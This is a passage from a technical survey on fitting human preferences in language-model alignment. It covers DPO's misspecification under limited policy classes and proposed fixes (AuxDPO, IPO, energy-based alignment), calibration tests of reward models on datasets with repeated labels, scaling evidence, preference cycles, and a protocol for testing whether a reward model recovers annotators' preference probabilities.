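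Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the original derivation of DPO assumes a tabular policy, which can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A network with d parameters can't do this. Its implicit rewards form a surface of at most d dimensions, in a space with one dimension for every combination of prompt and response. For a network with 10 billion parameters, the surface has at most 10 billion dimensions, but there are roughly 10²²⁴ possible texts of 50 tokens, so most reward functions lie off the surface.

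The same count applies to an ordinary reward model, which also has finitely many parameters. In both cases the true reward may be simple enough for the network. But one reason to expect more trouble with policies is that judging a response can be easier than writing one. A reward model can check a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors. A policy with the same reward gaps would have to make the right factors more probable before writing them, which requires factorising the number.

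The requirement also depends on β. Halving β doubles the differences in log-probability needed to represent the same reward gaps, so a network might be able to express the optimal policy at one value of β but not at another.

### A reversed preference with unlimited data

When the policy class is too small, DPO returns the closest preferences it can express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the fitted implicit reward r minimises

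Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(p_R(y ≻ y′ | x) || p_r(y ≻ y′ | x)),

where n counts how often annotators compared the pair, and p_R and p_r are the preference probabilities under the true and implicit rewards. This is the KL projection described earlier, with counts in place of the comparison distribution. Gopalan and colleagues call the divergence "reverse KL", but most researchers use that name when the fitted distribution comes first. Here the true probability comes first, as it always does in maximum likelihood. The penalty in RLHF is a different quantity, KL(π || π_ref), which compares distributions over whole responses.

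To show what can go wrong, they construct a problem with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer B to A with probability 0.73, A to C with probability 0.73, and B to C with probability 0.88. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, respectively. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely.

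The policy can make A more likely only by making B less likely. Its implicit reward is βθ higher for A than for C, and βθ lower for B than for C. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets θ above zero to match the annotators' preference for A. This lowers the probability of B, the best response.

The table gives the result for β = 1 and several mixes of comparisons. The correct probability of preferring A to B is 0.27.

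| Share of comparisons (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Predicted probability for A over B | Policy's probabilities for A, B and C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| One third each | 0.30 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.27 | 0.19, 0.50, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.77 | 0.54, 0.16, 0.30 | 1.87 |

In the last row, training reverses the annotators' preference between A and B and leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. If annotators compare A with B as often as B with C, this happens whenever they compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as either of the other pairs. The calculation assumes unlimited labels, no labelling errors and perfect optimisation, and annotators compare every pair, so the policy class is the only cause of the failure.

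An accurate reward model would avoid the mistake. Reinforcement learning with the true rewards and the same one-parameter policy would set θ to about −1.0 and raise the average reward to 2.42. But this assumes the reward model is more flexible than the policy. A reward model that could only give A and B opposite rewards and C a reward of zero would reverse the preference in the same way.

### The large-β approximation and AuxDPO

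To analyse larger models, Gopalan and colleagues assume that β is large. The penalty then keeps the parameters within a distance of about 1/β of their starting point θ₀, and a linear formula approximates the implicit reward:

r(x, y) ≈ β ∇log π_ref(y | x) · (θ − θ₀),

where the gradient says how the log-probability of the response changes with each parameter. This replaces the curved surface of implicit rewards with a flat one. If the log-probabilities are smooth in the parameters, the error shrinks like 1/β.

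They state the three-response example for large β as well, but the reversal occurs at any β because the gaps between the implicit rewards are exactly proportional to θ. The large-β approximation matters more for their remedy, AuxDPO.

AuxDPO uses the fact that a limited policy can't respond to every feature of the reward. In the example, a small change in θ moves probability between A and B and hardly affects C. The best θ for reinforcement learning therefore depends only on the reward gap between A and B, and for large β it is −0.5/β. DPO has to fit the comparisons with C using the same parameter, which moves θ away from its best value.

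AuxDPO adds an auxiliary number δ(x, y) to each implicit reward, so that the policy alone no longer has to fit all the comparisons. These numbers must not change which policy is best. In the linear approximation, this means that δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y | x) must average to zero over the reference policy's responses. In the example, A and B must have the same δ, while C's can be anything. With θ = −0.5/β, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a constant. Adding δ = 1.5 to the first two gives 1, 2 and 0, which have the same gaps as the true rewards 2, 3 and 1. All three preference probabilities now match the true ones, so the result no longer depends on which pair annotators compare most.

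AuxDPO agrees more closely with reinforcement learning when β is large. At β = 10, it sets θ to −0.050, and the exact optimum is −0.053. At β = 1, it moves θ only half as far as it should, to −0.5 instead of −1.0. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β between 0.05 and 5 in one experiment, so the approximation may be poor in ordinary use, although how large β needs to be depends on the size of the rewards.

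For language models, AuxDPO learns two auxiliary numbers per training pair, one for each response. The reason this helps is unclear when developers train the whole network. The auxiliary numbers are constrained by one equation per trained parameter, and parameters usually far outnumber training pairs. If the gradients for different responses are linearly independent, the only exact solution sets every auxiliary number to zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately, with a penalty computed on one batch at a time, so the numbers can be nonzero. Some of the benefit may therefore come from an effect the theory doesn't cover, such as less overfitting.

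AuxDPO did improve accuracy, though. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters initially got 25.4% right on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on other MMLU-Pro questions raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The team also checked how often three models gave the better of two responses a higher probability, and AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. It also did significantly better when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, as one would expect if a limited policy class causes the problem. These tests measure accuracy, so they don't show whether AuxDPO brings the predicted preference probabilities closer to the annotators'.

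### Several policies with the same loss

DPO can also fail when there are too few comparisons, even with a tabular policy. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the DPO loss may have several minimisers, only one of which is the policy that RLHF aims for. For that policy, the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt.

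Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities, but annotators compare only A with B and prefer A 70% of the time. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when A is 7/3 times as likely as B. Each of these policies satisfies that condition:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Policy 2 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Policy 3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The third policy almost always generates C, which no annotator has judged, and it makes the popular response A less likely than before training. The DPO loss can't rule this out because it contains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. In RLHF, the reward of C is just as uncertain, but the KL penalty covers every response the policy generates, so C becomes this common only if the reward model gives it a high reward.

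The ambiguity disappears if the comparisons cover every response that the reference policy can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove uniqueness for a related loss, assuming that the reference policy, the trained policy and the distribution from which developers draw the compared responses all give positive probability to the same responses. The same condition guarantees uniqueness for DPO in the realisable case. If developers draw the two responses independently, every pair has a positive probability of comparison, so any minimiser must match all the reward gaps. These gaps determine the policy completely because its probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the remaining constant. The same argument would hold if the comparisons linked every pair of responses only indirectly, through a chain of other responses.

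Hong and colleagues stress that the number of possible responses is infinite. This alone doesn't give the population loss several minimisers, because pairs drawn from a language model that gives every text nonzero probability satisfy the support condition. But any real dataset leaves out nearly all texts, so the probabilities learned for the missing texts depend on how the network generalises.

In a preliminary experiment, Hong and colleagues measured the implicit rewards of responses written for other prompts, which annotators would almost never prefer. After DPO training, these mismatched responses had rewards that weren't much lower than those of ordinary rejected responses. To address this, they propose Energy Preference Alignment, which compares each chosen response with its rejected partner and several mismatched responses at once. Without the mismatched responses, the loss is the same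 as DPO's. It did better than DPO in their tests on open benchmarks.

They derive the method from a model in which the probability that a response is preferred to all others is proportional to exp(R). They prove that this model always has a unique maximum-likelihood fit, but the theory requires examples drawn from that distribution. In practice, they use the winners of ordinary pairwise comparisons and argue that these are close enough. The method replaces one assumption about the data with another, and it adds comparisons that no annotator made.

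Thin coverage is a problem even when the supports match. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* measures coverage with a coefficient, the average of π/π_ref over the trained policy's responses. If training raises a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the coefficient is about 250, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 2.8 nats. The KL penalty is therefore mild even when the policy moves to responses that the data barely cover. The paper reviews results showing that the number of comparisons DPO needs grows with the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. Its alternative to DPO adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows linearly with the coefficient. This method's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match.

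### When unanimous preferences cancel the KL penalty

If annotators always prefer A to B, no finite reward gap fits their choices, as we saw for ordinary reward models. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this makes the KL penalty ineffective. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by exp(gap/β), which is infinite when the gap is infinite, however large β is. The optimal policy therefore never produces B, even if the reference policy produces it half the time.

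The same thing can happen by chance when a pair has only a few labels and they all favour A. DPO then pushes the probability of B towards zero.

RLHF may be less vulnerable in practice because developers regularise the reward model or stop training it early. If this leaves a reward gap of 6, raising β from 2 to 6 reduces the factor on A's odds from 20 to 2.7. DPO has no separate step that fixes the gap before β takes effect, so with a higher β, training can widen the gap further. Stopping DPO early also limits the gap, but the protection then comes from the length of training.

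Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, a method that keeps the KL penalty effective. It maximises the policy's average probability of beating a response from the comparison data, minus the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(s/β), where s is the response's weighted Borda score. This score lies between 0 and 1, so the factor stays finite even when preferences are unanimous.

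IPO reaches this policy with a squared loss. Let h be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is

(h − 1/(2β))².

DPO keeps rewarding a larger h, whereas this loss penalises h for exceeding 1/(2β). With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the two methods give A these probabilities:

| Annotators who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 5 |
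|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

One simulation used a dataset with a single label for each pair of three responses, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO converged to a policy that always chose A at every penalty strength the researchers tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

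IPO gains this stability but loses the ability to recover the preference distribution. With more than two responses, IPO's target policy depends only on each response's average probability of being preferred to its opponents, so the probabilities for individual pairs cannot be recovered from it. These averages also change with the choice of opponents, even when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, whereas DPO's target in the realisable case does not. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study such effects because its solution has an explicit formula in which the sampling distribution and the reference policy play separate roles.

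Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also report a simulation in which IPO favours a response that beats each of three others 75% of the time, while DPO favours one that beats a single rival 99% of the time and loses to the other two 75% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the first response has a Borda score of 0.75 and the second about 0.50, so the exact minimiser of the population DPO loss would also favour the first. The difference must therefore come from the sampled data or the optimisation rather than from a general property of the DPO loss.

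IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the IPO loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not how far each probability moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves give an example in which the data never include one of three responses. Infinitely many policies then minimise the IPO loss, and they can give the missing response almost any probability.

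## Tests on trained reward models

Developers mostly compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the response the annotator chose. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has recovered the preference distribution, because it depends only on the order of the rewards, which any increasing transformation preserves. For example, cubing rewards of 2, 1 and 0 gives 8, 1 and 0, which leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the predicted probability of preferring the first response to the second from 0.73 to 0.999.

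Suppose annotators prefer one response with probability 0.7 in every pair, and a reward model predicts this exactly. Its accuracy is 70% and its loss is 0.611 nats. Multiplying every reward by 5 keeps the accuracy at 70% but raises the predicted probability to 0.986 and the loss to 1.29 nats, almost twice the loss of a model that always predicts 0.5. To test whether a reward model recovers the preference distribution, researchers have to compare its predicted probabilities with how often annotators make each choice.

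### Calibration against correct answers

Among the pairs for which a calibrated model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators choose that response 70% of the time. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Most items in this benchmark consist of a prompt with one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted the four rewards into the probability that each response is the best, sorted these predictions into ten bins, and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of correct responses. Their formula divides each reward by the sum of all four, which matches the Bradley-Terry model only if the rewards are exponentiated first. The expected calibration error is the average difference across bins, weighted by the number of predictions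 in each.

The best-calibrated models tended to be accurate. This correlation was strongest on the tests of safety and staying on topic, and weakest on mathematics and following precise instructions.

However, the benchmark's labels mark correct answers, not how often annotators prefer each response. Suppose annotators choose the correct answer over each of three wrong ones 80% of the time. A model that matched them exactly would give the correct answer a 4/7 probability of being the best, and each wrong answer 1/7. Because the correct answer is always labeled the best, this model would have a calibration error of 0.21. A model that was certain of every correct answer would have perfect accuracy and no calibration error, even if annotators often disagreed with it. This may explain part of the correlation.

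A low calibration error doesn't prove recovery either, because calibration only requires predictions to be right on average among responses with the same predicted probability. A model that gave all four responses the same reward would predict 0.25 for each, and since a quarter of the responses are correct, its error would be zero. The model in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated but wrong about every pair, because it predicted 0.7 for both medical and cooking questions when the true probabilities were 0.9 and 0.5.

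A model can correctly predict how often each response ranks first and still be wrong about preferences between pairs. In a case adapted from Thies and colleagues, annotators rank three responses in the orders A–B–C, B–A–C and C–A–B equally often. Each response comes first a third of the time, as a model that assigns them equal rewards would predict. But that model also predicts an even split between A and B, when two thirds of annotators prefer A.

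### Pairs with several labels

According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), most existing datasets have too few labels per pair to estimate preference probabilities reliably. The paper instead uses labels from the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ten for each of 5,000 prompts in one of its training sets. These labels can be used to estimate the AI model's preference probabilities, but people's may differ.

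*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) found four suitable public datasets, three of them with human labels. The last column of the table gives the expected majority share if every annotator flipped a coin.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels per pair | Average majority share | Majority share from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
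| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | about 72% |
| PersonalLLM | AI scores | 10 | 76% | 62% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 7.6 | 84% | about 65% |

Coin flips produce large majorities because a handful of them rarely split evenly. The share for MultiPref is even lower than coin flips would give, presumably because its annotators could also declare a tie. Four labels give little information about any single pair's preference probability. If that probability is 0.7, four annotators split evenly about a quarter of the time and are unanimous about as often.

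Halpern and colleagues used these datasets to train groups of up to eight reward models. The share of models in a group that give a response the higher reward should match the share of annotators who prefer it. On held-out prompts, groups of two to four models often came closer to the annotators' share than any single model could, because a single model can only give a share of 0% or 100%. If 70% of annotators prefer A, one model that gives A the higher reward has a squared error of 0.09, whereas three models that split two to one for A have an error of 0.001.

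This comparison ignores the sizes of the reward gaps, so it doesn't show that a single reward model fails to recover the preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one model with a gap of 0.85 predicts a preference probability of 0.7 and has no error.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, provide the numbers for a more direct check. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label. The table compares each model's average confidence (the probability it gives to the response it favours) with its accuracy on all annotators' labels. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated.

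| Dataset | Training labels | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority choice | 0.762 | 0.663 |
| MultiPref | All labels | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority choice | 0.725 | 0.683 |
| HelpSteer2 | All labels | 0.688 | 0.678 |

These results fit the theory well. Models trained on all labels are about as confident as they should be, while those trained on majority choices are overconfident by 10 and 4 percentage points on the two datasets. The check is rough because each test set has only about 500 pairs and ties may affect confidence and accuracy differently. The majority-trained models would have looked better on both datasets if judged only by accuracy.

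Developers can also correct overconfidence after training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) does this for published reward models with histogram binning, which replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency among pairs with similar predictions. This brought predictions closer to the observed frequencies on both datasets with reported results. But like label smoothing, binning can turn probabilities that satisfy the cycle condition into ones that don't. Dividing all rewards by the same number avoids this problem.

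### Where annotators disagree

A model can have the right average confidence and still fail to distinguish pairs on which annotators agree from pairs on which they disagree. Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if its annotators disagree about which response is better, unless none of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. If the reward models had recovered the preference distribution, their confidence should be closer to 0.5 on these pairs. The table shows the average confidence of the models trained on all labels.

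| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejects the majority's choice | 0.669 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators declare a tie | 0.580 | 0.631 |
| Annotators diverge | 0.663 | 0.678 |
| Annotators diverge, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.690 | 0.694 |

The models' confidence falls clearly for ties. For diverging pairs, it falls slightly on HelpSteer2 and hardly at all on MultiPref, where it is highest for pairs with strong preferences on both sides. Their confidence seems to reflect whether two responses are equally good, but not whether people disagree about which is better.

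This alone doesn't prove that the models failed. If every pair had a preference probability of 0.7, four annotators would agree on some pairs and split on others by chance, and a perfect model would be equally confident about both. It matters more whether disagreement can be predicted from the text.

A reward model can identify diverging pairs to some extent. Zhang and colleagues trained another model to predict the mean and variance of each response's reward, and used both to find these pairs. They scored it by AUROC, roughly the chance that a method ranks a random diverging pair above a random pair of the other kind, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while using the low confidence of the Bradley-Terry model trained on all labels scored 0.438 and 0.489. The new model's accuracy was at most 1.6 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry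 model's, so accuracy would hardly have revealed the difference.

The comparison somewhat favours the new model, which also learned from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred a response, information that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use. In principle, low confidence is also a poor signal of disagreement, because a reward model should predict 0.5 both for a pair that everyone finds equal and for one that divides annotators evenly.

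The researchers examined samples of diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed. Differences in how much detail people wanted played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. More data would help a model learn how common each taste is, but it would not remove the differences in taste.

In their experiment on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, Siththaranjan and colleagues measured disagreement across a whole dataset. They calculated r², the share of the total variance in the models' predicted value distributions that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread for each response. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r²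 for the combined data therefore revealed its conflicting standards, although the training data did not show which standard applied to which pair.

Here the researchers knew that the data mixed two standards, and they didn't compare the predictions with repeated labels of the same pair. When Zhang and colleagues tried the first version on labels from ordinary annotators, it scored 0.549 and 0.573 at identifying diverging pairs. Its accuracy was 53% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, more than 10 points below the Bradley-Terry models. Everyday differences of taste are evidently harder to detect than a mixture of two sets of instructions.

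### More comparisons and larger models

The consistency claim concerns what happens as the data grow. An early measurement appears in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which fits accuracy on helpfulness data with the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model's size adds half a point. The pattern was much less regular on another set of comparisons. The formula must also fail eventually, because it grows without limit while disagreement between annotators puts a ceiling on accuracy. With a ceiling of 84%, for example, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach it at about 240 million comparisons.

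Researchers can compare a model's loss with the entropy floor, which makes loss more informative than accuracy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one. They then measured the loss on 12 test sets of three kinds:

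- On adversarial tests, where one response contains a planted error or misses the point, the loss fell steadily with more data for all model sizes.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding problems with known answers, the loss fell consistently for the largest model, while the smallest failed to improve on any of them.
- On subjective tests, which used votes from Chatbot Arena, expert ratings from HelpSteer2 and judgements by GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or even rose.

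The entropy floor predicts part of the difference between the test sets, because it is close to zero for questions with a known answer and much higher where people disagree. The majority shares reported by Halpern and colleagues give a rough floor for individual HelpSteer2 labels. If 74% of annotators chose the majority option on every pair, the floor would be 0.57 nats. If they were unanimous on 48% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be 0.36 nats. The public version of the dataset combines several annotators' ratings and leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so its floor is probably lower.

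The entropy floor can't explain why the loss rose on some subjective tests, since a rising loss means the model's predictions are moving away from the annotators' preferences. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, while the Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch raised the loss. Adjusting for style made the 72-billion-parameter model better than the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help.

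Overconfidence may also contribute. If 55% of readers prefer one answer and a thousand of them vote, that answer will almost always win, so labels based on vote totals can be nearly certain even when the preference is slight. Suppose a model agrees with 65% of individual users. Its loss is 0.65 nats if it always predicts 0.65 for its favoured response and 0.87 nats if it always predicts 0.9, although its accuracy is the same. In their style analysis, the researchers also refitted the scale of the rewards to each test set, which should remove much of this effect. More data still brought no improvement, so overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation.

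None of the subjective tests uses the annotators or the comparisons that the model learned from, so they don't test the consistency claim itself. The training loss is a better test because the model saw each pair only once, so its loss on each new batch measured how well it predicted fresh data. The loss fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs and dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, so it hadn't settled at a floor after millions of comparisons. Without repeated labels, we can't say how far above the floor it was.

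When the team trained ordinary reward models on three other human preference datasets, accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes (adjusted for style) rose slowly with dataset size. Models with 72 billion parameters scored 64.8% after 7,000 comparisons, 65.1% after 100,000 and 68.1% after 800,000. The datasets came from different sources, so size may not be the only cause.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a much smoother trend, in which a power law in model size explains 99% of the variation in validation loss. But those models learn to distinguish between policies instead of predicting human labels. The power law also has no constant term, so it implies the loss approaches zero as models grow. A curve for human preferences would need a constant at least as large as the entropy floor.

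### Evidence of cycles

The datasets with repeated human labels seldom contain the triangles needed to test the cycle condition. Halpern and colleagues report that MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR average between 1.8 and 2.0 pairs per prompt, whereas a triangle needs three. PersonalLLM has about 25 pairs per prompt, but AI models scored its responses.

Even with complete triangles, a few labels per pair aren't enough to detect a violation reliably. In the earlier triangle with three probabilities of 0.8, the log-odds sum to 1.39 instead of zero. With four labels per pair, the standard error of this sum is about 2.2, so chance alone could easily produce a sum that large. About 40 labels per pair would reduce the standard error to half the size of the violation. For the milder violation that arose from pooling opinionated and indifferent annotators, the same relative precision would take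 about 84 labels per pair.

Part of Thies and colleagues' study, on people's rankings of political parties and films, provides some indirect evidence. They first trained a separate classifier for each pair of items to predict which one a person would rank higher. These classifiers were well calibrated. They then found the Bradley-Terry strengths that best fitted the classifiers' probabilities, but the resulting predictions were poorly calibrated.

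Calibration changed, so the classifiers' probabilities must have violated the cycle condition. If they had satisfied it, the fitted strengths would have reproduced them exactly. The underlying preferences may still satisfy the condition. Separate classifiers make separate errors, and the political dataset contains only 170 rankings of six parties, so estimation error could account for some of the violation.

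The reasons for disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found also make it unlikely that the data fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because the data pool people who want detail with people who want brevity. We can infer little from this about how large the violations of the model are, or how often they are severe enough to produce Condorcet cycles.

### A test protocol

Developers could test recovery directly with the following protocol. They collect 200 prompts with four responses each and obtain 20 labels for each of the six pairs per prompt, or 24,000 labels in all. The annotators must come from the same population as those who labeled the training data and receive the same instructions. The developers assign annotators at random, show the two responses in random order, and avoid giving anyone two pairs from the same prompt, which would make the labels dependent. They keep every label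 and use none for training.

**Estimating the entropy floor.** The entropy of the observed frequencies is too low on average because small samples tend to be more lopsided than the population. For a preference probability of 0.7, the true entropy is 0.61 nats, but the estimate averages 0.46 with four labels and about 0.59 with 20. Adding 1/(2n) for n labels removes most of this error, except for nearly unanimous pairs. Subtracting the corrected entropy from the reward model's loss on the labels gives an estimate of the model's KL divergence from the annotators. If the difference is close to zero, the model has recovered the preference probabilities of these pairs, at least on average.

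Developers can group response pairs by the predicted probability that annotators prefer the first response, then plot each group's average prediction against the share of annotators who chose the first response. If the predictions are too extreme, the likely causes are memorised labels, training on majority choices or a data filter that favours the expected winner. If they are too close to 0.5, label smoothing, a strong regularisation penalty or stopping training too early may be responsible.

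If the points lie on the diagonal but the loss is well above the floor, the model is averaging over pairs that annotators treat differently. It may lack the relevant features or have too few comparisons to learn them. Errors on individual pairs reveal this more directly. Halpern and colleagues show that having few annotators adds a fixed amount to the squared error, which repeated labels make it possible to subtract. For a pair with n labels, observed frequency f and prediction q, the quantity

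(f − q)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

equals the squared error of q on average over samples.

For each prompt, the developers find the four rewards that best fit the 120 labels, without using the network, and compare their log-likelihood with that of six probabilities fitted separately, one for each pair. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, twice the difference averages about 3, because there are six probabilities but only three independent differences between the rewards. Over 200 prompts, the total should be about 600, with a standard deviation of 35. A much larger total would show that no scalar reward fits, however large the network. If many pairs are nearly unanimous, simulated labels give a more reliable expected total. Pooling the prompts lets the test detect an average misfit of about 0.002 nats per label, although 20 labels per pair are too few to test most sets of three responses separately.

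The result also shows where the reward model's error comes from. For example, if the entropy floor is 0.55 nats, the best scalar rewards have a loss of 0.56, and the network has a loss of 0.62, then 0.01 nats of the excess loss comes from the Bradley-Terry formula and 0.06 from the network or its training data.

A further check on triangles tests whether a mix of people with consistent rankings could explain a violation. Nobody with a consistent ranking can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so each person agrees with at most two of the three, and the three probabilities should add up to at most 2. If the measured sum exceeds 2 by more than chance would explain, some annotators' choices must depend on which two responses they see together. Modelling groups of annotators separately wouldn't fix this, but a model that takes both responses as input might.

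To test whether the predictions depend on the mix of comparisons, the developers train a second reward model on the same data but give some kinds of pairs, such as those between two strong responses, four times the weight. They choose the weights without looking at the labels. They also retrain the original model several times on new samples of the data with different random seeds, to measure how much the predictions vary without reweighting. If reweighting changes the predictions no more than this, the mix of comparisons has no detectable effect on them. A larger change means that fitting some pairs better makes the fit to others worse, or that the comparisons only weakly determine some reward gaps.

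Repeating the test with more training data helps separate these causes. If the change shrinks as the data grow, that suggests estimation error, made worse by weak connections between the responses. If the change persists, the model class can't match the annotators, and the triangle test then shows whether the cause is the Bradley-Terry formula or a network that is too limited.
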